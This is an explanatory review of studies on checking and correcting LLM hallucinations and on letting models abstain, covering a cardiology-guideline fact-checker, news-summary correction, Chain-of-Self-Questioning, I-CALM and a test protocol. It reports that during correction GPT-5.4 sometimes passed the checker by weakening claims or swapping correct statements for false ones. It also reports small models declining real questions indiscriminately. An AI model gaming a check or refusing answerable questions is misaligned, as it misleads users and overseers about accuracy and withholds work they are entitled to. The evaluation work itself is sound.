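Only a refuted claim triggers a rewrite, so unverifiable claims reach the user unchecked. In an answer about a patient, these claims may include the conclusion about what that patient needs.

Masimov and colleagues compared four search settings. One kept each guideline table whole, and another split many tables into single recommendations or rows. The other two also used split tables, but one searched only the right guideline and the other searched only the right section of it. Three runs of each setting produced 1,920 final answers. The four settings shared the same first answers within each run, so there were only 480 first answers.

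### Fewer than half of the rejections were right

On the first pass, the checker rejected 606 claims across all settings and runs. The researchers sorted them into four groups.

| Label | Rejected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Checker's error: agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Other source: correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8.3% |
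| Other version: follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

The checker's precision, the share of its rejections that were true hallucinations, was therefore about 47%. Someone asking about the current guideline would presumably want to know that an answer is out of date. If the 37 outdated claims are also counted as errors, precision rises to 53%.

The labels are open to some doubt. A practising internist, one of the paper's three authors, confirmed the true hallucinations but not the checker's errors. GPT-5.4 also judged all 606 claims from the same passages, and it rejected 113 of the 235 that the researchers had labelled as checker's errors. If the researchers were wrong about all 113, the checker's precision would be 66%. But GPT-5.4 and the checker may have misread the same passages in the same way.

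The checker rarely rejected good claims, despite its low precision. It accepted 14,274 claims and rejected 322 that weren't true hallucinations, about 2% of the good claims. Those 322 make up more than half of the rejections because true hallucinations were rare.

Requiring both models to reject a claim before the system acted would have helped somewhat. The system would have made 383 rejections, 234 of them correct. Precision would have risen to 61%, but the system would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations.

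### What one run catches

The same claim often appeared in several runs or settings, so Masimov and colleagues grouped the repeats. This left 160 distinct rejected claims, of which 59 were true hallucinations. The table shows how many of the 59 each setting caught. The single-run figures are averages over three runs.

| Search setting | Precision | Caught in one run | Caught in at least one of three runs |
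|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Split tables | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Split tables, right guideline | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Split tables, right guideline and section | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Searching only the right section gave the best results, but the checker made only about 150 rejections in each setting, so a 6-point gap in precision could be due to chance.

Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs when recall matters. The case for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each run seems to have started from a newly written answer. The checker can't catch a hallucination that the new answer doesn't contain, so some of the apparent misses may come from differences between the answers rather than failures of the check. Finding an error in a second answer also doesn't help a user who receives only the first, unless both contain it.

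Pooling the results also adds false alarms. Together, all the runs and settings caught all 59 hallucinations, by definition, but 101 of the 160 distinct claims they rejected were not hallucinations. Requiring at least three of the four settings to reject a claim leaves 75 rejections, of which 38 are hallucinations (64% of the 59).

These percentages also leave out any hallucination that every check missed. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, avoided this problem by using medical answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had already marked the errors. With the best of four search methods, GPT-5.4 caught 25.6% of the errors, at a precision of 56.4%. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high used eight times as many reasoning tokens but did not change recall. When the researchers also counted claims with missing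 or conflicting evidence as errors, recall rose to 55.8% and precision fell to 47.1%.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in an earlier study of cancer guidelines, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. They report detecting up to half of the hallucinations. Their corrections improved 12% and 20% of the answers to two sets of guideline questions, and 40% of the answers about real patients whose cases had gone to a hospital's tumour board.

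### Errors that correction introduced

In the cardiology study, correction stopped when the checker no longer refuted anything, which happened in 85–95% of cases. The answer may then have been right, but GPT-5.4 could also pass the check by making a claim vaguer or replacing a correct statement with a false one. The next table shows what happened to the 59 true hallucinations and the 75 distinct claims that the checker had rejected by mistake.

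| Outcome | True hallucinations | Rejected by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept despite the rejection | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 38 distinct hallucinations and turned 15 correct claims into false ones. The checker caused most of these new errors. When it objects to a correct threshold, GPT-5.4 receives an instruction to fix a fault that doesn't exist, and any change to the number makes it wrong. A better writing model wouldn't solve this unless it also refused bad instructions.

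After the last round, the checker was still rejecting 76 claims in the final answers, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%) and had failed to fix another 26, which were original hallucinations. Of the remaining six, three followed another edition of the guideline and three were new.

The count of 17 errors here may be too low. The audit links 44 of the 606 rejections to harmful rewrites, so the checker may have accepted some of the false claims that correction produced.

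### What the 1.7% leaves out

The 49 genuine errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which gives the study's headline figure of 1.7%. That figure covers only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end, so an answer counts as free of errors if the checker accepted its false claims.

Masimov and colleagues estimated how many accepted claims were wrong. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 had disputed 11 of them on a second look, and three of those were wrong. The other 89 were a random sample of claims that GPT-5.4 had also accepted, and two of those were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their share of all accepted claims gives an error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

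The errors were small but could matter to a doctor. Two answers gave the threshold for an episode of fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute, when the guideline's is 170. Another listed a treatment as recommended, but the guideline lists it as one that doctors should consider.

A rate of 3.2% per claim becomes much larger per answer. The 14,274 accepted claims come to about 7.4 per answer. If errors occur independently, the share of answers with at least one is

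1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 21%,

and the interval runs from about 5% to 40%. Errors that cluster in the same answers would lower this share, but even the bottom of the range is three times the headline figure. The reviewed claims came from the first check, so the calculation assumes that later rewrites left accepted claims alone, as GPT-5.4's instructions required. It also leaves out errors among the unverifiable claims, which the internist did not sample.

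The study's other main conclusion, that checking reduces hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude", has a similar problem. It compares 284 hallucinated claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. The number of hallucinated claims falls from 284 to 49, or by 83%. Both counts exclude errors that the checker accepted, about 452 assuming an error rate of 3.2%. Including them, the total falls from about 736 to 501, a reduction of roughly a third. Across the interval for the error rate, the reduction ranges from 19% to 62%.

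By the same estimate, the checker caught about 39% of the false claims on its first pass (284 of 736), with a range of 23% to 75%, so its false acceptance rate was around 61%. Yet of the claims it either accepted or refuted, it refuted 4.1%, close to the estimated 4.9% that were false, because its false alarms partly offset its misses. The same happened with GPT-5-mini in the grading study.

All these estimates are rough because they rest on five errors found by one doctor. They still show that 1.7% can't be read as the share of answers that contain an error.

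The review also suggests that human checking would be most useful for claims that GPT-5.4 disputed. Those claims were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, though the 27% figure is based on only 11 claims.

### Memory, web search or the original article

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) varied the source of evidence, whereas the cardiology study varied how the system searched one set of guidelines. The news study used 819 summaries from a dataset built by altering names and other details, such as changing "astronomers" to "biologists" in a summary about a space telescope. GPT-4o-mini tried to correct them with Chain-of-Verification and with RARR, a similar method whose prompts include worked examples. The answers to the checking questions came from the model's memory, from web search or from the original article.

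An entailment model estimated the probability that each corrected summary contradicted the accurate, human-written one. A separate language model scored factual accuracy out of 100. The ranges cover three search engines.

| Evidence | Contradiction, Chain-of-Verification | Contradiction, RARR | Factuality, Chain-of-Verification | Factuality, RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 42% | 40% | 45 | 62 |
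| Search-result snippets | 34–41% | 32–40% | 42–50 | 49–60 |
| Passages from the web pages found | – | 30–32% | – | 50–51 |
| Original article | 18% | 19% | 63 | 67 |

Using the original article as evidence lowered the contradiction score the most. Compared with using memory, it cut the score by 24 points with Chain-of-Verification and 21 with RARR, more than half in both cases. Web search cut it by at most 10 points.

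The results of Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes only partly support their conclusion that correcting facts effectively requires external search. RARR's factuality score was higher when it worked from memory than when it used any of the search engines. Passages from full web pages lowered its contradiction score, but they also lowered the estimated probability that the corrected summary supported the accurate one, from 45% to 24–28%. Some summaries had apparently drifted to related material that neither agreed nor disagreed with the original. When Llama 3.1 70B used Chain-of-Verification, its contradiction score was 11% from memory and 13–20% with search.

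The study gives no scores for the summaries before correction, so it shows how the sources compare but not how much any of them reduced hallucination. The errors were also planted, so they may have been easier to spot than natural ones. Some corrections were odd. For example, one Chain-of-Verification summary reported that a company's chief executive had been arrested, then added that there was no information about the arrest.

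Searches for medical evidence have the same weakness. When Huang, Dai and colleagues replaced their collection of medical texts with web search, the share of errors that GPT-5.4 caught fell from 25.6% to between 15% and 17%. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026), models labelled 1,752 health claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the evidence. F1 averaged over the three labels was 0.33 with no evidence, 0.34 with research abstracts from a search of PubMed, a medical database, and 0.65 with the dataset's own reference evidence. The search raised F1 from 0.12 to 0.50 on questions drawn from research papers, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.22 on a set of public-health claims, many of which came from news and rumours that research abstracts don't address.

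Checking is much more reliable when the checker already has the right document. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of how well models write medical guidelines, GPT-4.1 judged whether a cited reference supported each of 200 claims. Its verdicts agreed with the majority verdict of three medical experts at a kappa of 0.79.

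## Testing self-checks when a model may decline to answer

When no reliable document is available, a model can still decline to answer if its self-check suggests the answer may be wrong. Since even random refusals reduce the number of wrong answers, a good test should measure whether the model declines questions it would have got wrong more often than those it would have got right.

### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

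Most self-checks begin with a draft answer. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, introduces Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which has the model assess its knowledge before it answers:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it would need.
2. For each piece, a separate prompt asks for the fact the model would rely on and its confidence in that fact, from 0 to 100.
3. A program averages the confidence scores. If the average reaches a threshold, the model receives the accepted facts and either answers or abstains. Otherwise the program records "I don't know".

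In the "grounded" version, scores of 95, 90 and 70 average 85, so the model would answer with a threshold of 80 but not with one of 90. A "critical" version averages the scores of only the facts that the model labels essential, and an "adaptive" version adds minimum scores for those facts and a final check for contradictions.

Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 17 conditions were the three versions at five thresholds each, plus two baselines in which the model had to choose an option. In one baseline the model answered directly, and in the other it was told to think silently first. The table gives averages over the eleven models, with the threshold at 90 for the three versions. The share of questions answered correctly is coverage minus the wrong-answer rate.

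| Condition | Stages per question | Accuracy among answers | Coverage | Wrong-answer rate | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 87.2% | 100% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Silent reasoning | 1 | 86.9% | 100% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| Grounded | 3 | 89.7% | 87.6% | 8.9% | 78.7% |
| Critical | 3 | 89.6% | 88.6% | 9.2% | 79.4% |
| Adaptive | 3–4 | 89.6% | 86.5% | 8.9% | 77.6% |

There can be more model calls than stages because Step 2 uses one prompt per fact. A question that needs four facts takes six calls.

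Compared with silent reasoning, the grounded version avoided 4.2 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost 8.2 right ones. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about twice as bad as a missing right one. The model chose which questions to decline better than chance, since the baseline had answered 31% of the declined questions wrong, compared with 13% of all questions. The trade-off was much better on 300 real Google queries, which five of the models answered in their own words. On these, the grounded version avoided 13.8 wrong answers per hundred and lost only 3.2 right ones.

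Şenol also compared each model with itself, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the eleven differences by size and calculates how often such a one-sided pattern would arise by chance. All eleven models improved, which gives a p-value of 1/2¹¹, or 0.0005. This is the smallest value possible with eleven models, and it would be the same if every model had improved by a tenth of a point. Withholding answers at random would also lower the wrong-answer rate and produce the same p-value. The rise in accuracy among the answers given is better evidence, because random withholding wouldn't raise it consistently. That rise averaged 2.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 4.2.

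The eleven models may not be eleven independent confirmations. Eight of them scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when answering directly, including GPT-5.5 and a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters. Models that different should not know almost the same amount, so the questions or the scoring probably limited their scores.

Şenol didn't compare the method with simply letting the models abstain, so the experiment can't show whether the method works better. The models had to pick an answer in both baselines, whereas the last prompt in the chain includes "abstain" as an option. Even with the threshold at 50, the models declined 5.4% of questions, and some of those refusals may have occurred just because abstaining was an option.

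### I-CALM and the forced best guess

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include plain permission to decline. The paper's own method is a single prompt that asks for a confidence score, states the payoff for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining), and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

Their test has two stages. The model first answers or says "I don't know". After each refusal, a second prompt makes it give its best guess, which the experimenter grades but doesn't count as an answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions and then guesses on the other 30:

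| | Answer or guess right | Answer or guess wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Declined, then guessed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Two measures follow from the columns:

- **Error capture:** the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declined to give, 20/40 = 50%.
- **Retention:** the share of would-be right answers that it gave, 50/60 = 83%.

Adding the share of errors caught to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting 1, gives a score called J, which is 0.33 here. Perfect choices about when to decline would give 1. A model that declined 30 of 100 questions at random would on average catch 30% of its errors and keep 70% of its right answers, for a J of 0.

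The next table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts. "Confidence cutoff" means ranking the model's answers by its stated confidence and keeping just enough of the top ones to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Model and method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
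| GPT-5 mini, confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
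| Llama 3 8B, confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.49 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's refusals were mostly sensible. It declined to answer about 44 of every 100 questions, and its best guess was wrong on 35 of those 44.

Plain permission to decline gave erratic results. Llama declined almost every question and GPT-5 mini declined 71%, but with Gemini, plain permission did practically as well as I-CALM. Per hundred questions, a Gemini user would have seen 47.5 right answers and 22.9 wrong ones with plain permission, and 47.9 and 22.7 with I-CALM. J was higher with I-CALM almost entirely because Gemini's guesses on the questions it declined were worse. About 6.6 of those guesses per hundred questions were right, compared with 9.3 under plain permission. J can therefore rise when the forced guesses get worse, even if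 the answers users see barely change. Using the same set of best guesses for every prompt would avoid this problem.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% over the confidence cutoff. That figure is the average of three percentage changes: −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama. Llama's gain accounts for most of that average, but Llama was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

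GPT-5 mini also didn't decide whether to answer by calculating the expected payoffs. With the standard payoffs, answering beats declining when the chance of being right is above 70%. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, but in a test of extreme payoffs the error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%, although declining then always scored higher than answering. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the question depends on models adjusting to it, which GPT-5 mini hardly did.

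### Error against coverage

When a system gives each answer a confidence score, its user can set a threshold below which it declines to answer. An error-against-coverage curve shows the effect of every threshold. For the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20% and so on, it plots the error rate against the share of answers kept. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat.

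The table shows points from the curves of two imaginary systems that each get 70 of 100 questions right when they answer everything.

| Coverage | System A, wrong answers | System A, error rate | System B, wrong answers | System B, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 30% | 30 | 30% |
| 80% | 14 | 17.5% | 17 | 21.3% |
| 60% | 6 | 10% | 9 | 15% |
| 40% | 2 | 5% | 4 | 10% |

If A's developer chooses 80% coverage and B's developer chooses 60%, B has the lower error rate (15% versus 17.5%). But A makes fewer errors whenever both answer the same number of questions. Real curves can also cross, and then the better system depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

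Zong and colleagues plotted the results for all their payoff settings for GPT-5 mini, with and without the principles, and the points lay close to a single curve. The different prompts mostly changed how often the model declined, and the error rate changed with it. When set to answer the same share of questions as I-CALM, the simple confidence cutoff had a lower error rate.

Raising the confidence threshold may also affect coverage less than expected. In Şenol's TruthfulQA test, raising it from 50 to 80 reduced the grounded version's coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because most confidence scores were near the top of the scale.

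### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and a self-check then corrects 60 wrong answers but changes 25 right ones to wrong. The net gain is 35 correct answers, and accuracy rises from 70% to 73.5%.

McNemar's test asks whether such a gain could be luck. It ignores the 915 questions that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the check had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

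(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = 35² / 85 = 14.4.

A value would exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time, and 14.4 about once in 7,000 tests. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.7 to 5.3 points.

Someone who had only the two accuracies might treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The usual test for that case gives a p-value of 0.08, so the same gain would look inconclusive. It counts the differences in difficulty between questions as noise, although both accuracies come from the same questions. The accuracies also hide how many answers the check disturbed:

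| Fixed | Broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 70% | 73.5% | 35.0 |
| 60 | 25 | 70% | 73.5% | 14.4 |
| 235 | 200 | 70% | 73.5% | 2.8 |

The check in the last row ruins more than a quarter of the right answers, and its net gain could easily be luck.

The test can also be applied to published counts. When GPT-3.5 revised its CommonSenseQA answers, it fixed 32 and broke 149 with the "find problems" wording, which gives a statistic of 75.6. With the neutral wording, it fixed 12 and broke 11, which gives 0.04. When so few answers change, an exact binomial (coin-toss) calculation is more accurate than the formula.

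If the model may decline, each question has three possible outcomes (right, wrong or declined), and the experimenter needs two tests. One compares wrong answers with the other two outcomes to measure the errors avoided, and the other compares right answers with the other two to measure the right answers lost.

### Why one run is not enough

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measured this by asking 18 models 544 questions six times each. The questions, which come in 136 families of four variants, are meant to be easy for people, and more than half involve an image. In the table, "mixed" means that four runs of the same question would include both right and wrong answers.

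| Model | Right in a single run | Right in all four runs | Mixed | Right in four runs of all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between runs. Its drop to 92.4% came mainly from having to get four different questions right. GPT-6 Luna's answers were much less stable. Across all models, about half the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

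These rates don't apply directly to factual questions. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the developers kept only questions that at least one earlier model failed in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently.

This kind of variation can still look like self-correction. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on 100 of 1,000 questions and always gives the same answer to the rest. Asking every question again, without any check, would change about 25 answers from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. An experimenter who tested a self-check and reported only the corrected answers would credit the check with corrections that a second attempt produces anyway. A plain second attempt is therefore a necessary control, and it should be allowed as many model calls as the check uses.

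Running the same 100 questions six times reveals little about how a model would answer a new one, so extra runs don't replace extra questions. Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families of related questions, because a model that fails one question in a family tends to fail the others.

A chatbot's answers can also change over weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a chatbot that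 stopped giving a coherent answer. Daily differences might come from software updates or new search results as well as from chance, so an experimenter should test a model with and without the self-check on the same days.

### A test protocol

A test needs both questions that the model should decline and questions that it should answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about invented terms and events, where any substantive answer is false. The three small models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real, common things, so part of their apparent caution was indiscriminate. Responses also depended on how the question was worded. When Jung and Gonen asked six models whether an invented thing existed, 16.2% of the responses treated it as real, compared with 33.4% when they asked what it meant.

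A refusal can contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 refusals by hand and found false claims in 11. One model wrote that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", then described a plane grounded by a train derailment in 2017.

| Question type | Questions to answer | Questions to decline | What to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Stable facts, from common to obscure | Questions that assume an invented person, place or term exists | The answer and any added details, against the facts |
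| Passage-based | Questions that the passage answers | Questions about the same passage with a tempting wrong phrase but no answer | Whether the passage supports the answer |
| Reasoning | Problems with a single final answer | Copies of those problems with a necessary number removed | The final answer and the first wrong step |

For each type:

1. Collect about 700 questions, a quarter of which the model should decline. Use 100 of them to choose prompts and thresholds, and keep the other 600 for the test.
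2. Ask each test question once, and tell the model that it may say "I don't know". Save the response. After each refusal, ask for a best guess in a separate prompt.
3. Run the self-check on the saved responses. As a control, spend the same number of model calls on asking the question again, and take the most common response.
4. Mix up the responses so that the grader can't tell which method produced them. Grade each one right, wrong or declined, and note any false claims in the refusals. Have a person label 100 responses from each method to measure the grader's errors.
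5. For each question, compare the saved response with the checked one. Count the answers fixed, broken and withheld, and apply McNemar's test. Report the wrong-answer rate, the error rate among answers and coverage together.
6. If the check lowers coverage, ask the model how confident it is in each saved answer. Drop the least confident answers until coverage is equal, then compare the error rates.
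7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least five times with the same version of the model. Average the runs for each question before calculating a margin of error, and keep questions about the same passage together when resampling.

With 600 questions, this test would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a check that fixes 6% of answers and breaks 2.5%. If the same share of answers changed but the net gain were only one percentage point, the test would need about 6,700 questions to have the same chance of detecting it.
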